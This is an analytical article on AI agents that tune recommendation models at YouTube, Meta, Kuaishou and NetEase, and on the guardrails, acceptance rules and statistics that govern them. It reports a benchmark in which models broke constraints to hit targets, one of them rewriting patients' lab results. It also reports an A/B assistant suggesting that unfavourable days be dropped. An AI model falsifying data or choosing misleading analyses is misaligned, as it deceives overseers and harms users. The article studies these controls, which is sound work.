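In the formal problem, every solution must meet the limits, but the prompt only asks the agent to respect one such limit, and the agent can't directly check whether a new model does. Its offline tools measure loss and correlations in old logs, while a new model's effect on an online metric is unknown until people use it. Even an agent that follows the prompt perfectly has to guess that effect from the journal and will sometimes be wrong.

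During a live test, the online agent also monitors the metrics and can stop the test if any of them crosses a threshold. Google doesn't say whether one of those thresholds is the 1 percent in the prompt, or whether exceeding it in a completed test automatically blocks a launch. So software probably stops some harmful tests, but Google's description doesn't establish that code enforces the 1 percent guardrail. At NetEase, Zhang and colleagues explain, deterministic code applies the guardrails and the language model has no part in the decision.

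*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how reliably a model would follow the instruction if it could measure the metric. The study tested 12 models in 40 invented workplace scenarios, each with a performance target and ethical, legal or safety constraints that conflicted with it. In one scenario, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified, and the model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

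Violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview violated its constraints in 35 of 80 runs, or 43.8 percent. When the researchers later showed Gemini its own actions, it rated 31 of those 35 runs unethical, which suggests that stating the rule more clearly would not have prevented most of them.

These figures are not estimates of how often YouTube's agent ignores its guardrail. The researchers built loopholes into some scenarios, AI models judged the results, and Google's published tests used Gemini 2.5, which the benchmark didn't include. A limit on a metric may also be easier to follow than an ethical rule that makes the task impossible. But results varied widely between models, which is a good reason to test an instruction on the model in question before treating it as a control. None of Google's published prompt variations removed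 the guardrail to see whether it made a difference.

Selecting candidates by offline score makes occasional violations of the limit more serious. Suppose the agent stays within the limit in 95 of 100 proposals, but breaking it greatly improves the offline score. The five proposals that break the limit could then score highest, and every candidate that goes on to a live test might be one of them.

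Agents can also exceed a total limit through steps that each look acceptable. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which several service agents dealt with the same customer in turn, and each could issue compensation. Company policy capped the customer's total compensation, but payments within each agent's own limit could together exceed the cap. Across the simulated workflows, steps that looked reasonable to each agent repeatedly broke company-wide rules. If the limit in YouTube's prompt applies to each change separately, increases from many launches could add up in the same way.

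### Meta's agents and a yardstick that people control

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a similar project at Meta that divides the work differently between agents and engineers. The agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, improve the model that ranks the search suggestions people see when they tap the search bar, before they type. Engineers choose the objective, redirect the agents' search when it stalls, review the final model and run the online experiment.

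That control over the objective soon mattered. The first version of the system selected changes by how well the model predicted clicks, and kept 10 of 64. But this measure gave too much credit for easy predictions, where people were heading straight for a particular result, and the offline gains did not reliably carry over to users. The engineers diagnosed the problem and replaced the measure with

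score = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error

The second term is the error in predicting what people do after the click, and a lower score is better. The engineers gave this term more weight because it had matched online results better in earlier experiments. Bing similarly learned to check its metrics against past changes after the bug that raised queries and revenue. If a change cuts click error by 0.010 but raises downstream error by 0.005, the score gets worse by 0.0005 and the agent rejects the change, even though it would have looked like an improvement on clicks alone.

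With the new score, the system completed 1,097 candidate runs in 31 days and accepted 325. To be accepted, a change had to beat a control run from the same round by at least 0.0005, roughly the difference that chance alone produces between training runs. The acceptance rate rose from 15.6 to 29.6 percent, but the engineers had also changed several other things and don't present this as a controlled comparison.

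Three of the ten largest improvements by Meta's agents also included new weights in the training loss, a task similar to that of YouTube's reward persona. Meta's system allows these edits, but as a safeguard it scores every result with the same formula on the same evaluation data, and the agents can't change either. YouTube's reward persona has no equivalent offline check, so a reward that looks good in the logs isn't tested against a fixed standard until the live test.

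The engineers reviewed the model that resulted from the 325 accepted changes, then ran a single A/B test of it for about a week. The number of searches rose by 0.23 percent, with a margin of error of 0.15. People may also search more because the results are poor, as Bing found, so data on what they did next is needed to show that the results improved. Li and colleagues report that downstream engagement moved in a positive direction but give no figure.

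The test also showed that the new model made the suggestions take longer to appear, which worsened a guardrail metric. Speed was not part of the offline score, so for a month an agent could accept a slower model whenever its predictions were better. Meta accepted the delay in exchange for the extra searches. The paper doesn't give the size of the delay, so outsiders can't judge that decision, but people at Meta could see both the delay and the gain in searches before they made it. Each accepted change is a separate entry in the code history, so the engineers could replay the sequence to find which ones slowed the model down.

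## Kuaishou: 374 agent ideas and guardrails that warn

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, routinely makes decisions like the one Meta's engineers made once, after a month's work, about whether more searches justified slower suggestions. It does so in AgentX, a system in which AI agents propose changes to its recommendations, write the code and analyse the A/B tests. AgentX's guardrails block a change outright only if it causes severe losses. If the loss is moderate, people decide whether to launch the change.

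### From 374 ideas to 10 launches

AgentX divides the work among three agents. The first proposes ideas, drawing on past experiments, system documentation, data queries and research papers. The second writes the code, and the third reads the test results and recommends keeping the change, discarding it or extending the test. People approve ideas before coding starts and create each experiment on the testing platform.

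Three copies of the system, called workers, ran for three weeks on the app's main video feed and on its life-service recommendations.

| Stage | Main feed | Life services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas proposed | 361 | 13 | 374 |
| Passed review | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Went live in a test | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Qualified for launch | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The system's technical report, *AgentX*, published in June 2026, compares the weekly output of one worker with that of one engineer.

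| Measure | AgentX worker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Changes that qualified for launch | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Gain in time spent in the app | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of ideas that qualified | 2.7% | 5.1% |

A worker produced nearly 14 times as many launchable changes as an engineer but only 3.7 times the gain in app time. Each qualifying main-feed change added about 0.07 percent if it came from the agents and roughly 0.21 percent if it came from an engineer. Such small gains leave little to offset any harm that the metrics miss.

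The success rates per idea are not quite comparable, because engineers discard many weak ideas before anyone counts them. Of the agents' 106 ideas that passed review, 9.4 percent qualified.

The main-feed launches raised time in the app by a cumulative 0.561 percent, according to the report, which doesn't describe a holdout comparison. If that figure is the sum of the eight measured gains, the optimizer's curse has probably inflated it. If all 95 main-feed changes had been useless, two or three would still have shown a significant gain in an ordinary test at the 5 percent level. Eight is clearly more than chance would produce, but one or two of those gains may be due to chance.

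### Why most ideas never reached users

Conflicts over experiment parameters accounted for 64.7 percent of the 268 rejected ideas. In these cases, another experiment already controlled the setting the idea would have changed, or the setting belonged to a different section of traffic. Another 14.5 percent needed data about users or videos that the system did not have. Only 1.2 percent, about three ideas, fell in the category for weak hypotheses, guardrail risks and changes likely to have no effect.

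That figure understates how many ideas looked risky, because Kuaishou assigned each rejected idea to the first category that applied in a fixed order, and this category came sixth of seven. For example, an idea that threatened a guardrail but also needed an occupied parameter counted only as a parameter conflict.

The figure is also weak evidence about the guardrails, which measure harm during the live test, because reviewers rejected these ideas for predicted harm before any user had seen them. The report doesn't say how many of the 100 live tests triggered a guardrail, or how many of the 10 successes needed an exception. AgentX records a reason for each failed test, such as a missing gain or a worsened guardrail, but the report gives no totals for the 90 changes that didn't qualify. The low rejection rate could therefore mean either that the proposals were harmless or that reviewers failed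 to foresee harm.

Kuaishou's team concludes that the bottleneck is operational and recommends checking which parameters are free before the agents propose ideas. If all 374 ideas had used free parameters and passed review at the same rate as the 201 without a conflict, about 186 would have reached live tests instead of 100. People would have had nearly twice as many guardrail warnings to review. The number of experiments running at once had already risen from 15 to 60 during the three weeks.

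### Three ways to avoid blocking good changes

The guardrails follow three principles, all meant to reduce what the report calls false negatives, which are good changes that the system wrongly discards.

The first principle is that each business area has its own guardrails. A change to video recommendations is checked mainly against the guardrails for video viewing, plus a small set of stability metrics that apply across areas. It doesn't have to pass every guardrail for live streaming, e-commerce and advertising. This avoids many false alarms but gives the other areas less protection. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another Kuaishou system, points out that the areas compete for a limited number of places in front of users, so a gain in one may suppress another.

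A company-wide metric can miss such a loss. If live streaming accounted for 10 percent of the time people spend in the app, a 2 percent fall there would lower the total by only 0.2 percent, and a small gain elsewhere could hide it. The live-streaming team would consider 2 percent a serious loss. *AgentX* doesn't name the shared metrics or give their thresholds.

Under the second principle, Kuaishou combines several business objectives into a "lifetime value" exchange score, and one worsening metric does not automatically block a launch. Combining metrics averages out some of their noise. Suppose four guardrails have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. One rule blocks a change if any of the four shows a loss above 0.15 percent, and another blocks it if their average loss is above 0.15 percent.

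| True effect of the change | Blocked by separate vetoes | Blocked by the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.1% |
| Loss of 0.4% on one guardrail | more than 99% | 16% |

The average almost never blocks a harmless change, but it usually lets the harmful one through. Tightening its limit to 0.035 percent would make false alarms as common as under the vetoes, and the average would then catch 90 percent of these concentrated losses. It would also block 90 percent of changes that lose 0.1 percent on all four guardrails, compared with 77 percent for the vetoes. A composite therefore suits harm that is spread across guardrails, but a search for one high score can easily find a change that concentrates its harm on one of them. Like any composite, the exchange score can also let a gain offset a loss, and Kuaishou has not published its weights.

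The third principle is that thresholds mostly flag changes for attention. Severe deterioration blocks a launch, moderate deterioration leads to human review, and some metrics are only monitored. Reviewers can approve a change with a moderate loss if they think the benefit is large enough, much as at Airbnb. They can also consider context that no formula includes, such as a known logging fault. However, a gain can offset the same loss twice, first in the exchange score and then in the review. The changes with the largest measured gains have the strongest case for an exception, and a search through many candidates favours those same changes.

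When Kuaishou tests a change on both of its apps, Kuaishou and Kuaishou Nebula, the agents have a stricter instruction. They must not decide to keep the change if it violates a guardrail on either app, even if it brings a gain on the other. NetEase, by contrast, applies fixed gates in code to its agents' proposals.

### A boost for shares and replays

The report's most detailed example began with a request to increase watch time in the main feed while keeping "real-show" stable, which apparently counts the videos that users are actually shown. The agent produced five ideas, one of which would have protected users who are sensitive to negative feedback. It chose another, which promoted videos with a high post-consumption value (PCV). PCV measures what people do after watching, such as sharing a video, saving it or playing it again. The first version used the formula

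score = B × (1 + β × P)

where B is a base score for relevance, P is the video's PCV and β is a fixed weight. The second version replaced it with

score = D × (1 + β(u) × max(P − τ, 0))

Here D is a base score oriented towards watch time, and β(u) varies with how active the user is. The last term, which the report calls a quality gate, gives no boost to videos whose PCV is below the threshold τ.

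The report gives these results from the live tests.

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| User watch time | +0.021% | +0.071% |
| Watch time per person | +0.034% | Not reported |
| Real-show | Not reported | +0.118% |
| Active devices | −0.023% | Not reported |
| Average use per device, ages 18 to 30 | −0.032% | Not reported |
| Diversity measures | Slightly lower, no figures | Not reported |
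| User-experience guardrails | Not reported | "Stable", no figures |

The system did well to withhold the first version. Its gains were statistically unreliable, and the analysis also covered metrics other than watch time, which showed fewer active devices and a narrower range of interests in what users saw. Those losses were about as small as the gains, so they may also have been noise.

But the report doesn't say whether the second version corrected them. It gives no uncertainty intervals for either round and no second-round results for active devices, younger users or diversity. "Stable" may mean only that no guardrail changed significantly.

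The quality gate may also fail to do what its name suggests. The agent had concluded that the first version rewarded clickbait, which people also share and replay. Suppose a useful tutorial has a base score of 10 and a PCV of 0.4, and a clickbait video has a base score of 9 and a PCV of 0.9. With β at 0.5, the first formula gives the tutorial 12.0 and the clickbait 13.1. Adding a gate at 0.4, with the base scores and β unchanged, lowers the tutorial to 10.0 and the clickbait to 11.3. The gate removes the tutorial's boost and widens the clickbait's lead from about 9 to 12.5 percent.

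A threshold on PCV filters out weak signals, such as a few stray replays, but it can't separate good videos from clickbait with a high PCV unless Kuaishou has built another measure of quality into P.

The larger gain in watch time could have come from the new base score rather than the gate, because the second version replaced a base score for relevance with one oriented towards watch time. Kuaishou changed the base score, the gate and the user weights together, so the test can't show which change produced the gain. AgentX still stored the lesson that all three make PCV more reliable, and that lesson can inform later proposals.

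AgentX's offline model research has a stricter rule for learning from results. Each proposal must state in advance what the training logs should show if the change works for the claimed reason. In one test, accuracy rose slightly when a new component was added, but the logs showed that the component was almost inactive, so the system did not record the gain as a success. After a one-line correction, the component became active and the gain was about seven times as large. For the PCV change, a similar rule could have required evidence that the extra watch time came from videos above the threshold.

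### A fault that ranking accuracy could not register

People reviewing a model can also notice faults that its score doesn't measure. AUC, for example, measures how well a model ranks likely outcomes above unlikely ones. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a September follow-up, describes an agent's change that raised AUC from 0.7737 to 0.7789. A business review then found that the live model's predictions were too high.

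AUC does not reflect this fault because it depends only on the order of the predictions. A model that predicts chances of 4 and 8 percent for two items whose true chances are 2 and 4 percent still ranks them correctly. The reviewers therefore gave the agents the new task of bringing the total of the predictions closer to the total of the observed outcomes while keeping the gain in AUC.

In offline tests, the agents' repair reduced the error in the totals by about 23 percent. But the repaired models had an AUC of about 0.775 and kept only about a third of the original gain, which was less than the usual variation between repeated runs of the same model. The offline models had also predicted too little before the repair, whereas the live one had predicted too much, so the repair may not have fixed the fault the reviewers found.

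Yang and colleagues recommend finding a good ranking model first, then requiring the final version to meet the other business constraints. This is sensible, but somebody has to know what those constraints are. In about 25 days, the agents completed 636 experiments that changed a model, and 560 produced a model with a higher AUC than the business's existing one, often because they started from a version that already had a higher AUC. People can't examine that many models for faults nobody has identified. The paper reports gains from five live tests, but only in broad ranges, such as 0.3 to 0.8 percent for watch time, and without guardrail results.

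### A second agent, with its guardrail results

Jiang and colleagues report the figures missing from the PCV example. Their system, A/B Agent, searches a library of Kuaishou's past experiments for ideas, proposes a strategy, and adjusts it after each live test. Human experts can stop a strategy that endangers the system, but they don't modify it or judge its benefits.

In Kuaishou's short-video shopping feed, the agent tested five strategies in eight days, while an expert working on the same problem needed ten rounds over 14 days. Each test used 10 percent of live traffic and a control group of the same size. The core metric was the value of goods sold, and the guardrails were watch time, live-stream sales, and platform-wide sales and orders. The table shows the core metric and two of the guardrails, with confidence intervals in brackets.

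| Strategy | Sales in the feed | Live-stream sales | Sales on the whole platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's final version | +2.68% (−0.22 to 5.58) | −0.64% (−1.99 to 0.71) | +0.40% (−0.26 to 1.06) |
| Agent 1 | +1.12% (−3.38 to 5.62) | −1.25% (−2.60 to 0.11) | −0.36% (−1.04 to 0.33) |
| Agent 2 | +2.57% (0.20 to 4.93) | −1.14% (−2.51 to 0.24) | −0.12% (−0.78 to 0.55) |
| Agent 3 | +2.90% (0.38 to 5.43) | −0.11% (−1.57 to 1.35) | +0.64% (−0.03 to 1.31) |
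| Agent 4 | +3.25% (1.41 to 5.10) | +0.29% (−0.78 to 1.37) | +0.31% (−0.19 to 0.82) |
| Agent 5 | +4.83% (2.38 to 7.27) | +0.81% (−0.43 to 2.05) | +0.19% (−0.38 to 0.76) |

The second strategy shows the risk of giving each business area its own guardrails. It significantly raised sales in the shopping feed, but live-stream sales, in a neighbouring area, appeared to fall by more than 1 percent. The interval just includes zero, so the fall may be chance, but Kuaishou would have had no reason to check for it if it had looked only at the shopping feed.

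The test showed no harm to any guardrail from the fifth strategy. Jiang and colleagues describe it as improving all four, but every interval includes zero. It is the only one of the six strategies that would pass a non-inferiority test like Spotify's with a tolerance of 0.5 percent on each guardrail. Its advantage over the expert's version is less certain, because the difference in sales is 2.15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.8.

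To compare strategies, the agent uses a utility score:

utility = weighted changes in core metrics − λ × weighted guardrail losses

Improving a guardrail adds nothing to the score, so a gain on one guardrail cannot offset a loss on another. A large enough gain in sales still can, depending on λ. The system also multiplies each measured change by a confidence weight between 0 and 1 before scoring. This reasonably discounts doubtful gains, but it also discounts doubtful harms. With a weight of 0.4, the first strategy's 1.25 percent loss of live-stream sales would count as only 0.5 percent. A smaller, noisier test would therefore make a strategy look safer, whereas under Spotify's rule it would make the strategy harder to launch.

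The guardrail on platform-wide sales is meant to show whether the shopping feed is taking sales from the rest of the app. If the feed made 10 percent of all sales, a 4.8 percent gain there with no loss elsewhere would raise the platform's total by about 0.48 percent. The measured rise was 0.19 percent, and its interval includes both zero and 0.48, so the new sales could all be additional or could all have come from other parts of Kuaishou.

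The fifth strategy raised the value of goods sold by 4.8 percent but the number of orders by only 1.1 percent, so the average order was worth about 3.7 percent more. People may have found better products, or the feed may have steered them towards more expensive ones. Data on returns and refunds would help distinguish the two, but Jiang and colleagues report neither.

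## NetEase: 1,586 automated evaluations behind fixed gates

Kuaishou's guardrails mostly warn people, who can accept a moderate loss for a gain. NetEase applies stricter guardrails at an earlier stage. In its AutoLR system, AI agents propose and code changes to the ranking models of DASHEN, an app for video-game players. A fixed program then discards any change that worsens a protected metric beyond its tolerance. In September 2026, NetEase's engineers published an audit of the system that found a weakness outside these guardrails. The program could accept a change after one lucky result and then measure later changes against it.

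### Agents propose, programs measure, people launch

Several language-model agents draft proposals separately, and others look for flaws in them. Each proposal must list the files to be changed and the evidence that would show the new code is active. Before any code is edited, a program checks that the proposal would not change the objective or the evaluation code. Agents then write the code, and fixed programs train the model, compute the metrics and decide whether to keep the change. Engineers set the objective and the guardrails, choose which successful changes go into a live A/B test, and approve each launch.

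An agent in this system can't disregard a guardrail the way an agent at YouTube could disregard the 1 percent limit in its prompt. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent platform at Tencent whose quality checks include a threshold for A/B results relative to the baseline. The team treats these checks as conventions that the platform makes easy to follow, not as hard gates.

Code applies a rule consistently, but the numbers it uses can still be wrong. At Tencent, Ao and colleagues found that a faulty database join had duplicated rows two or three times and silently corrupted the training data for a whole modelling cycle. A fixed program would have applied its guardrails just as strictly to the corrupted data.

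### The decision rule

AutoLR evaluates each change on logged data, before any user sees it. For every protected metric k, the program checks that

q_k × (m_k(new) − m_k(baseline)) ≥ −ε_k

Here m_k is the metric's value and ε_k is its tolerance. The factor q_k is +1 if a higher value is better and −1 if a lower value is better. If any metric fails, the program discards the change. Otherwise it calculates Δ, the gain over the baseline in a weighted score that combines metrics for clicks and watch time, and then

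- keeps the change if Δ ≥ τ_keep,
- stores it if τ_pack ≤ Δ < τ_keep, and
- discards it if Δ is lower.

Keeping a change writes it into the working code, which becomes the new baseline. Storing a change saves it for possible later use and leaves the baseline unchanged.

In the following invented example, the program keeps gains of at least 0.001 and stores gains of at least 0.0003. It allows a protected metric, for which higher is better, to fall by 0.0005.

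| Change | Gain in score | Effect on the protected metric | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.0040 | −0.0008 | Discard |
| B | +0.0012 | −0.0002 | Keep |
| C | +0.0006 | 0 | Store |

Change A has by far the largest gain, but no gain can make up for breaking the limit. Kuaishou's reviewers could have approved it.

Like Airbnb's impact guardrail, the rule compares measured values with the limits and leaves no margin for error. It also uses only offline metrics, so harm that appears when people start using the new ranking can't be detected before the A/B test.

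### What the audit could recover

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed AutoLR's history from 4,250 log records. The records cover two DASHEN feeds, one that shows posts in one or two columns and one for immersive video. After removing duplicates, baseline runs and unfinished experiments, the researchers had 1,586 completed evaluations.

| | Single- and two-column feed | Immersive-video feed |
|---|---|---|
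| Evaluations with a recorded gain or loss | 810 | 773 |
| Share kept | 3.82% | 5.03% |
| Share stored | 12.58% | 7.35% |
| Share with a gain of at least 0.001 | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Evaluations with a recorded threshold | 480 | 0 |
| Detailed guardrail records | For some evaluations | None |

Judging from the shares, AutoLR kept about 70 changes in total. The engineers used 0.001 as a common reference value because the records often don't include the threshold that applied at the time.

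The surviving guardrail records show that the program blocked some changes whose scores were high enough to keep. But they cover only part of one feed, so the audit can't establish how often the guardrails worked. In the immersive-video feed, about 66 changes gained at least 0.001, and AutoLR kept only about 39. Guardrails may have blocked the others, or the threshold may have been higher than 0.001.

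To check its guardrails later, a company therefore has to save the value of every protected metric, the tolerance and the baseline version for each change, along with the final decision. Zhang and colleagues rightly did not count missing guardrail data as evidence that a change had passed.

### Nine launch reviews

The engineers also had records of nine launch reviews for the two feeds. Eight reported that total time spent on content rose by between 1.01 and 1.73 percent. Six reported an increase in content-consumption penetration, apparently the share of users who viewed content, and three reported more valid content views.

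These results show that AutoLR's changes can succeed with real users, but they provide little evidence about unmeasured quality. The published summaries include no confidence intervals or guardrail results. They list a metric as flat if the review did not report it separately, so an unreported fall would appear as flat. They also don't show how many changes failed in A/B tests. The records don't reliably link the offline candidates to the versions tested on users, so nobody can use them to check whether a higher offline score led to a better live result.

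### The KEEP ratchet

A model's score varies somewhat between training runs, even when the code stays the same. AutoLR has an optional setting that can raise the threshold for keeping a change to a chosen multiple of this variation, if NetEase has measured it by repeating runs. But the setting was off in the configuration the engineers audited, and no suitable measurements survived. The program therefore used its fixed threshold and could keep a change after a single run.

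Suppose run-to-run noise had a standard deviation of 0.0006. About 4.8 percent of changes with no effect, or 38 in 800, would then cross the 0.001 threshold by luck. That is close to the 4.7 percent of all changes that crossed it in the single- and two-column feed. The kept changes may still have been real improvements, because the true noise is unknown and the number of lucky crossings depends heavily on it. With a standard deviation of 0.0004, only about 5 in 800 changes with no effect would cross.

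Zhang and colleagues call the resulting problem the "KEEP ratchet". A failed experiment uses up one trial, but a change that AutoLR keeps by mistake becomes the baseline for later trials. Suppose a useless change appears to gain 0.0012. If the program compares later changes with that inflated score, a real improvement of 0.0015 will look like a gain of 0.0003, and the program won't keep it. If the program measures the baseline again, the false gain disappears, but the useless code remains and later changes build on it.

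False gains can also accumulate in the records. In the hypothetical case, the 38 lucky changes would average a measured gain of about 0.00125. If AutoLR kept them all and measured each new baseline afresh, the gains in its log would add up to nearly 0.05, even though the model had not improved.

The guardrails have a similar weakness. The program compares each change with the current baseline, so losses that are each within the tolerance can add up, as they can over many launches, unless the program also compares each change with a fixed reference.

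The immediate harm is wasted search, since people still decide what to test and launch. But NetEase pays only 3 to 4 yuan (roughly 50 US cents) in language-model fees per iteration, on top of the cost of training. Such low fees encourage more trials, which produce more lucky results. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes another system with the same mechanism. It runs one experiment at a time and makes any improved result its new baseline.

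### Proposed remedies

Zhang and colleagues recommend that AutoLR keep a change only if the gain is large enough to matter, every protected metric passes, and a repeat run under the same conditions confirms the result. Until someone has measured the noise, the program should not update the baseline, though it could store promising changes. They present these as design recommendations and have not tested them.

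In the hypothetical case, a repeat run would leave only about 2 of 800 useless changes crossing the threshold both times, if the errors in the two runs were independent. The extra computing would be modest because only changes that passed once need a second run. But a change with a true gain of 0.0015 would pass both runs only 64 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one run. Repeating the training also doesn't remove errors that come from using the same evaluation data twice.

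Experiments on AI systems that revise their own instructions give some idea of how such remedies might perform. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) had small language models answer maths and science questions while another model proposed edits to their instructions. In runs where no real improvement was available, a rule that accepted any edit with a higher score let through 13 to 21 edits per run on the maths task. In a separate check, 72 to 100 percent of these edits brought no gain. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

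Shawn's alternative works like a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 and uses only questions that exactly one version answers correctly. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the new version is right and by 0.5 if the current version is. It accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. An edit that is no better than the current version has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, however often the program checks the stake. In the runs with no real improvement available, this test accepted fewer than one edit per run.

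Like Spotify's limit, that 5 percent applies to each attempt separately, so false acceptances can still accumulate over a long search. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the error rate across all rounds and reports better final scores than Shawn's method.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found less benefit from stricter acceptance rules. Their models also rewrote their own instructions, and they checked progress on 600 questions kept out of selection. When a system chose among rewrites using the same 16 questions throughout, its final score overstated its accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the score overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

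They then tried two remedies much like those proposed for AutoLR. One chose a rewrite on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. The other adjusted the threshold using the noise in the current round's results and the typical effects of rewrites in an earlier pilot run. With 16 questions, complete runs under these rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below runs that kept any rewrite with a higher score. Neither difference was statistically significant, but neither rule showed any sign of an improvement.

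Part of the reason may be that a baseline with a lucky score is hard to beat, which also keeps out some harmful changes. The confirmation rule was also at a disadvantage because it split a very small set of questions in two, whereas NetEase would add a full second run. These results therefore don't show that confirmation would fail at NetEase, but they are a good reason to test it over a whole search before relying on it.

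Hu and Tang did report progress more accurately with a simpler step: they scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions the system had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. NetEase could similarly keep some logs out of the search and use them to compare the latest baseline with the original model.

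Those logs would have to stay out of AutoLR's memory as well. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) offers statistical guarantees for systems that reuse one evaluation set, but only if the proposer learns nothing from that set except which changes the system accepted. AutoLR's agents also use scores, logs and reasons for failure to make later proposals. This helps them avoid repeating mistakes, but it also makes it easier for them to overfit to quirks of the evaluation data.

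### When every number is correct

At NetEase, fixed programs compute the results and apply the rule. Meta's ABTest Agent, which helps staff retrieve and check A/B test results, leaves the launch decision to people. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that a language model chooses which analyses to run, while ordinary code computes every number the agent reports. For formal reports, a program also rejects any draft with an empty section or a table that it can't trace to an analysis.

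These controls prevent the model from inventing a result, but it can still choose a misleading analysis. In several sessions, the agent suggested removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users asked for this kind of help. One asked whether the variant was significantly better in any seven-day period, and another asked for valid reasons to drop a date that kept the result from being significant.

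This is p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired answer. The arithmetic in each analysis can be correct, but the usual error rates no longer apply because they assume the analyst did not use the results to choose the analysis.

The same practice can let a variant pass a guardrail it should fail. Suppose a variant's true loss exactly equals the tolerance. Under a rule like Spotify's, the variant has a 5 percent chance of passing a 14-day test. If someone drops the two days on which the guardrail metric looked worst and analyses the other 12 as if they were the whole test, the chance rises to about 20 percent, assuming daily results are independent and normally distributed.

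### Fixing the criteria before the test

Before such assistants existed, this kind of search was limited because each new metric, user group or time window might take an analyst hours. Now a user can ask for another in one sentence and get the answer in seconds. Daley and colleagues point out that every look is another chance of a false positive. Faster analysis makes it easier to find a version of the test that supports a launch if people choose the criteria after seeing the results, but extra looks can't change the decision if they fix the criteria beforehand.

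Meta now audits completed sessions for three warning signs: searching across metrics or time windows for a significant result, adding exclusions after seeing the data, and extending a test after looking at its results. People may look anywhere in the data when looking for a fault, but launch decisions should be based on the metrics, success criteria and duration set before the test began.

The distinction is sensible because some exclusions are legitimate. In one case, the agent found in ten minutes that a metric was counting events twice on days when experiment versions changed. Removing those days could be right, provided the company does it because of the fault and regardless of whether it helps the variant.

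Daley and colleagues do not report how many suspicious sessions the audit has found or missed. Because the audit covers completed sessions, it also happens after the user has seen the favourable answer. Meta could add a stronger control by having code calculate the launch result only from metrics and dates registered in advance, and label everything else exploratory.

Fixing criteria in advance works well for an A/B test because its data don't exist yet, but less well for offline evaluations like AutoLR's, which use data the system already has. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on language models, where a researcher can run an analysis repeatedly before committing to a plan. DASHEN's users create new logs every day, so NetEase could address this by fixing its criteria and then scoring a promising change on logs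 from days after the agent proposed it.
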